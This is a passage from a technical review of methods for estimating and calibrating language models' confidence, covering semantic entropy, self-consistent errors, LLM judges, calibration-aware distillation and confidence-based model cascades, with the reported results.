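They first paired questions with answers to other questions. The density separated the language model's own answers from these mismatched ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, which fell to between 0.75 and 0.84 with students trained on the other question set. The test is fairly easy, since a random answer is usually about something else. Such a check could help detect a corrupted cache of stored answers or irrelevant search results.

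Separating right answers from wrong ones was much harder, with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62. The density is high for any answer the language model would typically give, even a false one. Phillips and colleagues advise against using the density alone to detect errors.

In the third test, the student answered each MMLU question by picking whichever of the four original options had the highest density. It was right 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models got 36% to 55% right without seeing the options. So the distribution contains some information about which answer is correct, but too little to verify an answer.

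Flagging does not seem to require a detailed distribution either. The student with the highest AUROC on TriviaQA, the one for Ministral 8B, used a single Gaussian. It predicted one centre and a width in each dimension, so it could not represent two competing answers as separate peaks.

### The same false answer 32 times

If a language model has learned a common misconception and gives the same false answer in all 32 samples, semantic entropy and teacher dispersion are both zero, so neither would flag the answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors and do not claim that it helps when a model is consistently wrong.

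Phillips and colleagues suggest that their student can do better, because it learns a smooth relation between hidden states and uncertainty. If the question resembles others on which the answers varied, the student may predict a wide distribution even though these 32 answers agree. This could correct for cases where the samples agree by chance. A model that gives the same false answer to a question 95% of the time will give it in all 32 samples about 19% of the time.

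Smoothing is less likely to help with a firmly learned falsehood. If a question that elicits the falsehood is in the training set, its target is 32 copies of the false answer, and the loss is lowest when the student places a narrow peak there. The student will flag a new question of this kind only if its hidden state resembles those of questions with varied answers. Phillips and colleagues did not test the student separately on such errors.

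*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested other methods on self-consistent errors, defined as those where 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA for separating right answers from these errors and, separately, from errors where the sampled answers varied. The correctness probes were trained on either TriviaQA or SciQ, a set of science questions.

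| Language model | Semantic entropy, varying errors | Semantic entropy, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA probe, self-consistent errors | SciQ probe, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy detected errors that varied very well but did no better than chance on self-consistent ones. Three of its scores are below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary too, which makes them look riskier than the repeated errors. The correctness probes did much better, even when trained on different questions. These probes had two advantages over the one that Phillips and colleagues tested. They read the hidden state after the answer, and all the wrong examples in their training data were self-consistent errors.

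Correctness labels therefore supply information that repeated samples can't. Stated confidence also lacks this information if developers train it only on agreement between samples. The problem may grow with model size. Tan and colleagues found that, in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent.

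A second language model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. On the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues passed each question and answer through a second model, trained another probe on its hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised AUROC on self-consistent errors in TriviaQA to between 0.85 and 0.93. The method requires one pass through the second model and no additional answers.

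### An eight-billion-parameter judge

Phillips and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to grade each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. All the AUROCs they report depend on these grades. Qwen3-8B was also one of the seven models under test, so it graded its own answers as well.

Models of this size are imperfect judges. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human graders on TriviaQA, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.77, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88, and individual humans scored 0.96 against the majority of human graders. The model judges, especially the smaller ones, tended to mark answers as correct when in doubt. The comparison did not include Qwen3-8B, which may be a better judge than Llama 3.1 8B.

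The effect on AUROC depends on the kind of mistake. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a judge reverses each verdict at random with probability p, the measured value becomes

AUROC_noisy = AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p

This is accurate when right and wrong answers are about equally common. With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.74 and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Random mistakes bring the methods' scores closer together but do not change their order.

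Systematic mistakes by the judge can change how the methods rank. If the judge tends to accept false answers that the language model repeats, semantic entropy gets undeserved credit for rating them as safe. The correctness probe could also benefit, since it was apparently trained on the same judge's verdicts and may have learned its biases. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance can reach 0.04, and that using four judges roughly halves it. By that standard, the student's lead of 0.009 over teacher dispersion on TriviaQA is too small to mean much, but its deficit of 0.096 against semantic entropy is much harder to attribute to the judge.

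The methods rank in the same order on TriviaQA without Qwen3-8B's own answers, so self-grading does not explain the ranking. But Qwen3-8B also graded the other six models, so averaging over them does not remove its biases. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using several judges in future. A larger judge would also help. Tan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and found only one disagreement with human graders in 300 answers. Regrading the 7,000 TriviaQA test answers with such a model would show how far the results depend on using Qwen3-8B as the judge.

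## Stated confidence after on-policy distillation

Stated confidence is the number that a language model writes beside its answer. It is the easiest signal for a flagging rule to obtain, because it requires neither generating extra answers nor access to hidden states. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that on-policy distillation, a popular method, teaches models to state a confidence close to 1 whether or not they are right. As a remedy, they propose replacing the number that the student learns to write.

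### The student writes and the teacher scores

In most distillation, a language model learns from text that a teacher or a person wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, which its training never covered. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch. The student answers a question, and the teacher computes, at each token of that answer, the probabilities it would have given to the next token. Training minimises

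L = Σₜ KL(sₜ ‖ rₜ)

where sₜ and rₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token t, both given the student's answer up to that point. Since the student keeps writing new answers, it does not train repeatedly on one sampled teacher answer, which can narrow its distribution.

The teacher may be a larger model or, in self-distillation, the same model with extra information in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues study two versions of self-distillation. SDFT puts a worked example of the correct answer into the teacher's prompt. SDPO has the student attempt the question several times, uses an automatic checker to find a successful attempt, and puts that attempt into the teacher's prompt. The aim is for the student to answer as well without the solution as it does with it.

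SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions from 31.0% to 80.6%. But if the student ends its answer with a stated confidence, the loss covers those tokens too, so the student learns to state the confidence of a model that has seen the solution.

### Three propositions about a teacher with the solution

Zhang and colleagues write μ(x) for the student's chance of success on question x without the extra information z, and μ_T(x, z) for the chance of success with it. A calibrated student should state μ(x) as its confidence.

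Their first proposition assumes that z carries information about success that x does not. The student then can't determine μ_T(x, z) from the question alone, and the estimate that minimizes its squared error is μ(x). Suppose a hint raises the chance of success to 70% half the time and lowers it to 10% otherwise. The best estimate for a student that can't see the hint is the average, 40%.

The second proposition assumes that z also carries information about which answer the model will write. On average, the answers then vary less when z is known. Matching the teacher therefore pushes the student towards narrower distributions than the question alone would justify.

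The third result assumes that the extra information, averaged over z, never lowers the chance of success on a question and raises it on some. The average of μ_T is then higher than the average of μ, so the student's target is too optimistic. This result is little more than the assumption averaged over all questions, but the assumption is reasonable because developers choose correct solutions on purpose. The assumption also changes the first result. If training uses only the hint that leads to a 70% chance of success, the best estimate of the teacher's chance is 70%, although the student's own chance is still 40%.

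The first two assumptions are less secure. If a data set has exactly one worked solution per question, the question determines z, so z formally adds no information. The student's difficulty is then that it can't compute the solution from the question, and the two propositions don't cover that case. None of the three covers the confidence number that the model writes, either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a narrow distribution over answers leads the model to state high confidence, but this is a separate claim.

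A simpler cause may be that the teacher copies its confidence from the prompt. In the example of an SDFT teacher prompt in the paper's appendix, the worked solution ends with "Confidence: 1.0". A comparison with worked solutions that contain no confidence would show how much of the effect comes from copying and how much from having the answer in the prompt.

### Does distillation make overconfidence worse?

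Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the chemistry questions and on ToolAlpaca, where a model has to choose the right software tool and fill in its inputs. Besides ECE, they report the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, and a measure of discrimination called strict pairwise ranking (SPR):

SPR = P(c₊ > c₋)

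Here c₊ is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer, and c₋ is that of a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC counts a tie as one half, while SPR counts it as zero, so a model that always states a confidence of 1.0 has an AUROC of 0.5 and an SPR of 0.

| Model and task | Training | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | ECE | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | None | 31.0 | 0.897 | 58.7 | 0.587 | 0.307 |
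| | SDFT | 49.1 | 0.972 | 48.1 | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| | SDPO | 80.6 | 0.935 | 12.9 | 0.157 | 0.571 |
| Qwen, tool use | None | 64.7 | 0.971 | 32.4 | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 67.6 | 0.996 | 32.0 | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| | SDPO | 66.2 | 0.973 | 31.1 | 0.298 | 0.504 |
| Olmo, chemistry | None | 33.8 | 0.831 | 49.3 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| | SDFT | 45.2 | 0.882 | 43.0 | 0.429 | 0.397 |
| | SDPO | 63.0 | 0.949 | 31.9 | 0.286 | 0.505 |
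| Olmo, tool use | None | 54.4 | 0.911 | 36.7 | 0.367 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 67.6 | 0.981 | 30.5 | 0.304 | 0.503 |
| | SDPO | 68.0 | 0.985 | 30.5 | 0.314 | 0.494 |

Distillation narrowed the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons with the original model, although they write that it systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap. In every comparison, mean confidence rose, but accuracy rose more, and ECE fell. The original models' stated confidence was already 0.83 to 0.97, which left little room for an increase. The distilled students are still badly overconfident in most settings, but much of that overconfidence was already present in the original models.

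Discrimination, measured by SPR, fell in two comparisons and rose in six. The worst case is Qwen on tool use after SDFT, where SPR dropped from 0.396 to 0.085. The reported accuracies suggest a test of only 68 requests, of which this student got 46 right and 22 wrong. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 1,012 pairs, and the right answer had the higher confidence in only about 86 of them. Nearly all the other pairs were probably ties, since the mean confidence was 0.996, so a confidence threshold can flag almost nothing.

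A model can raise its SPR simply by stating more distinct confidence values. One that states a random confidence with many decimal places would score about 0.5. An SPR of s only places AUROC between s and (1 + s)/2, depending on how many of the remaining pairs are ties. For the SDFT student on tool use, AUROC can't be higher than 0.54, so its ranking was little better than chance at best. For Qwen on chemistry, the increase in SPR from 0.307 to 0.387 could reflect better ranking or merely fewer ties.

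Zhang and colleagues also describe a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", in which more capable models remain overconfident. They asked 12 large models the same chemistry questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, as the law predicts, with 71.9% of its answers right and a mean confidence of 0.997. But Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.838, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. Overconfidence is therefore common, but capable models can avoid it. The comparison can't show that on-policy distillation is the cause, because it doesn't vary how the models were trained.

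### Replacing the confidence target

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), which keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but changes the confidence target. For each training question, the student makes K attempts without seeing the solution, and an automatic checker grades them. The share of correct attempts estimates μ(x) and becomes the target. If 3 of 8 attempts are correct, the target is 0.375, whereas plain self-distillation would have used a value near 1.

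The student then writes another answer. CaOPD replaces the confidence in that answer with 0.375, and does the same to the confidence at the end of the worked solution in the teacher's prompt. It does not change the loss function. Where the student starts writing its confidence, the loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, and only the teacher has 0.375 in its prompt. The method therefore depends on the teacher copying the number from its prompt. The reasoning comes before the confidence, so the change hardly affects what the student learns about answering.

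With eight attempts, the target has a standard error of

√(0.375 × 0.625 / 8) ≈ 0.17

so a question with a true success rate of 0.375 will often have a target of 0.25 or 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that calibration improved up to about eight attempts and changed little beyond that, while one to four attempts left the student overconfident. With one attempt, every target is 0 or 1. A student that sees "1.0" on half of the similar questions and "0.0" on the other half can match both by writing each number half of the time, but it has no reason to write "0.5". SDPO already makes several attempts per question, so CaOPD can reuse them. With SDFT, the extra attempts add to the training cost. In neither case does the finished student need more than one attempt.

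For tasks without an automatic checker, Zhang and colleagues compare the student's attempts with an answer that the teacher writes after seeing the worked solution. If all eight attempts agree on the same false answer and the teacher's answer is correct, the target is 0, whereas the answer would count as safe under semantic entropy. On Qwen after SDFT, the ECE with this substitute was 0.271 on chemistry and 0.240 on tool use, compared with 0.266 and 0.228 with the checker. Someone must still supply the worked solution.

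The next table compares plain distillation with CaOPD, with the plain result first in each cell.

| Model and task | Base method | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | ECE | SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | SDFT | 49.1 → 50.0 | 48.1 → −11.8 | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.387 → 0.599 |
| | SDPO | 80.6 → 80.3 | 12.9 → −3.3 | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.571 → 0.669 |
| Qwen, tool use | SDFT | 67.6 → 70.6 | 32.0 → −0.7 | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.085 → 0.555 |
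| | SDPO | 66.2 → 70.9 | 31.1 → −5.7 | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.504 → 0.573 |
| Olmo, chemistry | SDFT | 45.2 → 44.8 | 43.0 → 8.1 | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.397 → 0.568 |
| | SDPO | 63.0 → 64.0 | 31.9 → 22.7 | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.505 → 0.654 |
| Olmo, tool use | SDFT | 67.6 → 72.1 | 30.5 → 17.0 | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.503 → 0.580 |
| | SDPO | 68.0 → 67.6 | 30.5 → 11.0 | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.494 → 0.562 |

CaOPD lowered ECE and raised SPR in all eight comparisons, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. Every SPR is now above 0.5, so every AUROC must be too. The clearest gain is on Qwen tool use with SDFT, where AUROC was at most 0.54 before and must now be between 0.555 and 0.78.

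CaOPD's calibration is worse than its smallest gaps between average confidence and accuracy suggest. Zhang and colleagues call the −0.7-point gap on Qwen tool use exceptionally well aligned, but ECE there is still 0.228. The gap is small because the student is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, and these errors cancel in the average. Its Brier score is 0.242, while a student with the same accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.706 would get a better score of 0.208. That constant student would be useless for flagging unreliable answers, so CaOPD's better ranking matters more here than its calibration.

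### Rewarding the confidence of each answer

Reinforcement learning offers another way to train stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose RLCR, which gives an answer the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

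It might seem that a model could do well here by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals

p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer with a 30% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.09 on average, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. With a logarithmic penalty, the 30% answer would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, so the model would earn more by being wrong on purpose.

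Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of these passages from two-thirds of the questions, which gave the model a visible reason for doubt. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, reached an accuracy of 63.0%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, while RLCR reached 62.1%, 0.03 and 0.69. On six other question sets, RLCR's AUROC was almost the same at 0.68, but its ECE was 0.21. The model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, but most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA only rose to 0.09, while adding the analysis to the ordinary model only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

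Zhang and colleagues compared CaOPD, which builds on SDPO in this comparison, with RLCR and with CAR, a related reward that Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2026 for models that use tools. GRPO in the table is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers.

| Model and task | Measure | GRPO | RLCR | CAR | CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | Accuracy (%) | 74.5 | 65.8 | 61.6 | 80.3 |
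| | ECE | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.141 |
| | SPR | 0.522 | 0.546 | 0.645 | 0.669 |
| Qwen, tool use | Accuracy (%) | 65.7 | 61.9 | 60.2 | 70.9 |
| | ECE | 0.304 | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.133 |
| | SPR | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.540 | 0.573 |
| Olmo, chemistry | Accuracy (%) | 59.7 | 53.4 | 50.8 | 64.0 |
| | ECE | 0.353 | 0.229 | 0.243 | 0.241 |
| | SPR | 0.546 | 0.523 | 0.567 | 0.654 |
| Olmo, tool use | Accuracy (%) | 68.4 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 67.6 |
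| | ECE | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.230 | 0.180 |
| | SPR | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.539 | 0.562 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewarding calibration imposes a severe "capability tax". In their tests, RLCR was 3.8 to 8.7 points less accurate than GRPO. In tests by Damani and colleagues, the loss was 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. The two groups used different models and tasks, and each favoured one of the methods it compared, so the usual size of the loss remains uncertain. CaOPD had the highest SPR in all four settings, but it led RLCR by only about 0.02 on tool use.

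### Confidence in a question or in an answer

CaOPD sets the same confidence target for every answer to a question, based on the fraction of attempts that are correct. When 3 of 8 attempts are correct, the student learns to state 0.375 whichever answer it has just written. This can help the student rank answers to different questions, but it can't teach the student to rate a right answer above a wrong one to the same question.

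Even when the student's stated confidence is always correct, its AUROC depends on how much its success rate varies between questions. Suppose the student succeeds 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. If it states the correct success rate for each question, its AUROC is 0.90. If it succeeds 50% of the time on every question, equally accurate estimates give an AUROC of 0.5.

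The uncertainty distillation of Hager and colleagues gives each answer its own target, which is the answer's frequency among the model's samples, corrected by the fitted curve. The difference shows when a student answers "1912" in three attempts and "1913" in five, and 1912 is correct.

| Method | Target for "1912" (right) | Target for "1913" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-distillation | Near 1 | Near 1 |
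| CaOPD | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Uncertainty distillation | Curve at a frequency of 0.375 | Curve at a frequency of 0.625 |
| RLCR | 1 | 0 |

Uncertainty distillation can rate the two answers differently, but here it gives the wrong answer at least as much confidence as the right one, because the curve never falls as frequency rises. Of the four, only RLCR has a target that always favours the right answer. But the student's input doesn't show whether its answer is correct, so it can only learn how often answers of that kind are correct. A single result of 0 or 1 is also a much noisier measure of a question's difficulty than the average of eight attempts. This may be why CaOPD ranked answers at least as well as RLCR in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, despite its coarser target.

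Training on written answers can also make a model less accurate. To teach a model when to write "very low confidence", Hager and colleagues include some wrong answers in its training data, and the model also learns to give wrong answers. With a version of T5, an older Google language model, allowing up to three wrong answers per question raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but reduced accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%, so they allowed at most one in their main experiments. CaOPD and RLCR avoid this problem because neither trains the model to imitate wrong answers.

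Hager and colleagues' most useful result for flagging is the accuracy of the answers that the model labels with high or very high confidence. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B got 75.9% of these right, compared with 53.2% of all its answers. Hager and colleagues do not report ECE because their five verbal labels have no obvious numerical values, so their results can't be compared directly with CaOPD's.

### A stronger teacher without the solution

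On-policy distillation does not have to use a teacher that has seen the solution. In *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Cao, Jin and colleagues use a separate, usually larger model as the teacher, and ask why it has so little influence where the student is already confident. A common way to save computation is to compare the two models only on the token that the student actually wrote. If s and r are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for that token, the gradient for its logit is

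−(log r − log s) · (1 − s)

The factor 1 − s approaches zero as the student's probability s approaches one. Suppose the student gave the token a probability of 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.60. The gradient is only 0.023, although the student is far more confident than the teacher. In the main experiment, about 72% of tokens had a student probability above 0.9, and they contributed about 2.4% of the total gradient.

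Cao and colleagues instead treat each token as a yes-or-no prediction, which makes the gradient s − r. In the example it is 0.35, about 15 times as large. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher, the new loss raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 44.4% to 51.8%. Three other pairs of models gained between 1 and 2 points. The new loss also made the student less certain, so it gave fewer tokens a probability above 0.9.

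On 500 mathematics problems, students trained with the new loss had a lower ECE than those trained with the ordinary one. But Cao and colleagues measured confidence as the share of eight sampled answers per problem that agreed with the most common one, not as a number the student stated. They do not report how well that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones. Their loss might help to correct an overconfident "1.0", since that is also a token the student is very sure of. However, a stronger teacher's stated confidence would still be the wrong target, because a teacher that solves 90% of problems should state a higher confidence than a student that solves 60%.

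### New tasks and further training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether CaOPD's effect survives a change of task. They trained some students on one task and tested them on the other, and trained others on both tasks in turn and tested them on the second. All these students used SDFT, and the table again shows plain distillation first and CaOPD second.

| Model | Training | Test | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | ECE | SPR |
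|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Tool use | Chemistry | 36.7 → 44.3 | 0.961 → 0.334 | 0.599 → 0.358 | 0.353 → 0.348 |
| Qwen | Chemistry | Tool use | 66.2 → 64.7 | 0.991 → 0.954 | 0.329 → 0.307 | 0.166 → 0.332 |
| Olmo | Tool use | Chemistry | 32.9 → 38.1 | 0.903 → 0.752 | 0.574 → 0.371 | 0.287 → 0.411 |
| Olmo | Chemistry | Tool use | 50.0 → 54.4 | 0.872 → 0.864 | 0.381 → 0.320 | 0.360 → 0.428 |
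| Qwen | Tool use, then chemistry | Chemistry | 46.2 → 48.6 | 0.968 → 0.438 | 0.513 → 0.126 | 0.230 → 0.662 |
| Qwen | Chemistry, then tool use | Tool use | 64.7 → 66.2 | 0.999 → 0.768 | 0.352 → 0.253 | 0.000 → 0.510 |
| Olmo | Tool use, then chemistry | Chemistry | 42.9 → 42.4 | 0.926 → 0.458 | 0.500 → 0.147 | 0.262 → 0.459 |
| Olmo | Chemistry, then tool use | Tool use | 69.1 → 67.6 | 0.985 → 0.427 | 0.294 → 0.285 | 0.349 → 0.548 |

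Zhang and colleagues conclude from the first row that CaOPD teaches a general skill of turning internal uncertainty into a reliable number. ECE did fall from 0.599 to 0.358, but SPR was no better than with plain distillation, so the student had become less confident without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the opposite direction, its mean confidence was 0.954 and its accuracy was 64.7%, almost exactly as before any training. Olmo's SPR improved in both directions, but none of the four CaOPD students reached an SPR of 0.5 on an unfamiliar task, so these results don't establish that checking flagged answers would work better than checking answers at random.

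The students trained on both tasks did better. Qwen's SPR on tool use was 0.000 with plain SDFT and 0.510 with CaOPD. The results show that CaOPD can still teach calibrated confidence to a model that has already learned another task, though not fully reliably, since Olmo's mean confidence on tool use was 0.427 with an accuracy of 67.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as preventing "calibration forgetting", but they tested only the second task, and forgetting would show up on the first task after training on the second.

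Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Plain SDFT brought mean confidence close to 1 at every size, while with CaOPD it rose with accuracy. The smallest CaOPD student was right about 58% of the time, but its mean stated confidence was about 0.3. This is a large underestimate, although Zhang and colleagues say it faithfully reflects the model's limits. A rule that escalated every answer with stated confidence below 50% would probably escalate many correct ones. Choosing the threshold on held-out answers could allow for that. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such small students as the first stage of a cascade, but leave testing this to future work. Khan Academy has tried using stated confidence this way in practice.

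## Small models trained to hand doubtful answers to a larger one

The first model in a cascade needs to answer most questions correctly and have low confidence when it is wrong. Ordinary training directly targets only correctness. Fine-tuning a small model with Gatekeeper, a loss function from February 2025, targets both. Questions the small model answers with low confidence then go to a larger model, which stays unchanged.

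Gatekeeper takes its training targets from correct labels and the small model's own mistakes, not from the larger model, so it isn't distillation in the strict sense. But a developer could distil a student first and then apply Gatekeeper.

### Training on right and wrong answers

Gatekeeper sorts the training examples by whether the small model gets them right, and treats the two groups differently:

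L = α · L_right + (1 − α) · L_wrong

L_right = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ), summed over the examples it gets right

L_wrong = (1/N) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ U), summed over the examples it gets wrong

Here N is the total number of examples, pᵢ is the model's probability distribution over classes for example i, yᵢ is the correct class, and U gives every class the same probability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two groups.

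Suppose Gatekeeper is used to fine-tune a classifier with four classes. The classifier gives the correct class of one image a probability of 0.6. The loss for this image is −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and it falls to zero as the probability approaches 1. For a second image, the classifier gives 0.7 to a wrong class, 0.2 to the correct one and 0.05 to each of the others. The loss is now 0.52, and it reaches zero when all four classes have a probability of 0.25. Gatekeeper therefore lowers the model's confidence in its wrong answer but does little to teach it the right one, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would keep raising the probability of the correct class towards 1.

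With α = 0.5, both images count equally. With α = 0.1, the wrong answer counts nine times as much as the right one.

The model can't usually tell in advance which of two similar inputs it will get wrong, so its confidence settles on a compromise. Consider a group of inputs that look alike to a two-class model, which gives them all the same answer. Minimising the loss gives the following confidence:

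| Share of answers that are right | Confidence with α = 0.5 | Confidence with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.78 |

Neither setting gives calibrated confidence, although calibration is Gatekeeper's stated aim. But both rank the three groups correctly, which is enough for a rule that hands the least confident fifth of answers to the larger model.

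A student that makes few errors on its training data has little from which to learn doubt. If it gets 99.5% of 50,000 training examples right, it has only 250 errors to learn from, even if it will be wrong 15% of the time in use. Some of those 250 examples may have incorrect labels, in which case the student learns to doubt right answers. If it makes no errors, L_wrong disappears and the remaining loss raises confidence everywhere. Lowering α gives the few errors more weight but does not make them more representative. It would be better to fine-tune on examples that the earlier training did not use, where the student's mistakes should be more like those it will make in use.

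### Images, text and captions

Gatekeeper first tests its method on image classifiers, including one with only about 137,000 parameters. On every image set, the fine-tuned model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original model's did. Lower values of α generally improved the choice of which images to pass to the larger model but made the small model less accurate. The paper describes the small model as unlearning difficult cases in favour of easier ones.

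For language models, the Gatekeeper paper compares its fine-tuning method with two changes to the prompt. One asked the model to respond with low confidence if it was uncertain, and the other asked it to reply with "N". Neither reliably helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the model often failed to write "N" when it was wrong. Fine-tuning worked better, with the same trade-off between accuracy and escalation as for images. However, the loss applies to each token. If the model words a good answer differently from the reference, Gatekeeper treats the differing tokens as errors and trains the model to be less confident in them.

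The third set of tests used PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about images and writes captions for them. On classification, Gatekeeper again improved escalation but reduced accuracy. Captions are rarely entirely right or wrong, so the developers prompted another model, Gemini, to judge whether each caption meant the same as a reference caption, and used its probability of "yes" as a factuality score. Gatekeeper strengthened the correlation between PaliGemma's confidence and this score. The captioning result depends on Gemini's scoring. The language and vision-language tests each used only one model family.

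A loss of accuracy in the small model may be acceptable if the larger one makes up for it. To judge the whole cascade, the developers compare its accuracy with an ideal curve. If the small model has an accuracy of p_S and the larger one p_L, and a share r of the questions is escalated, the curve is

A(r) = p_S + r · (p_L − p_S) / (1 − p_S)

until r reaches 1 − p_S, and stays at p_L from there on. With accuracies of 85% and 93%, escalating exactly the small model's 150 errors in 1,000 answers would give 93%.

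A cascade can exceed this, although the developers call it an upper bound. Suppose the larger model gets 100 of those 150 questions right and 20 of the other 850 wrong. Its accuracy is still 93%. Escalating exactly the 150 errors now gives 950 right answers, or 95%, because the cascade keeps the small model's answers to the 20 questions the larger model gets wrong. The formula assumes that the larger model never fails where the small one succeeds. A cascade's potential gain therefore depends on which questions each model gets wrong, as well as how many.

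### Estimating the larger model's confidence before calling it

Gatekeeper lowers the small model's confidence on a question that neither model can answer, so the cascade sends the question to the larger model and gains nothing. Suppose the small model has an 80% chance of being wrong on question A, and the larger model could correct one in ten such errors. On question B, the small model has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the larger model could correct nine in ten. Escalation then has an 8% chance of correcting an error on A and a 36% chance on B, but a rule based on the small model's confidence would escalate A first.

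One could avoid this by also using the larger model's confidence, but running the larger model to obtain it would defeat the purpose of the cascade. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, estimate it from the question alone. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (2026) distinguishes routers, which pick a model before any answer exists, from cascades, which decide after the first model has answered. Warren and Dras use information from both stages.

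Their small model is Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and the larger one is the 70-billion-parameter version. The system takes three steps:

1. The small model answers a multiple-choice question. The system records the probability of each option at the final layer and also computes what the probabilities would have been at earlier layers. An option that leads from an early layer onwards may be more reliable than one that overtakes the others at the end.
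2. A proxy, a separate network with 86 million parameters, reads the question and estimates how likely the larger model is to be right. To train it, Warren and Dras ran the larger model once on a set of questions, sorted its answers into ten groups by entropy, and used each group's accuracy as the target.
3. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, takes the numbers from both steps and estimates the chance that the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. If this chance exceeds a threshold, the question goes to the larger model.

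The next table gives accuracy averaged over every share of escalated questions, from none to all. The usual rule, "top probability", escalates the questions where the small model's highest final probability is lowest. The last column replaces the proxy's estimate with the larger model's actual confidence, which a real cascade would not have.

| Test set | Random choice | Top probability | Small model's layers only | Layers and proxy | Layers and actual confidence |
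|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| ARC, easy | 82.5 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| ARC, challenge | 67.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| MMLU | 52.9 | 54.1 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 46.5 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 |

Using the small model's earlier layers improved on the usual rule on all five datasets. Adding the proxy improved results further on three of them, most clearly on MMLU, and worsened them slightly on the other two. On MMLU, the proxy predicted from the question alone whether the larger model would be right, with an AUROC of 0.724. MMLU's subjects vary widely, which may make difficult questions easier to recognise. On the other datasets the proxy's predictions were only rough, and Warren and Dras found it poorly calibrated in general.

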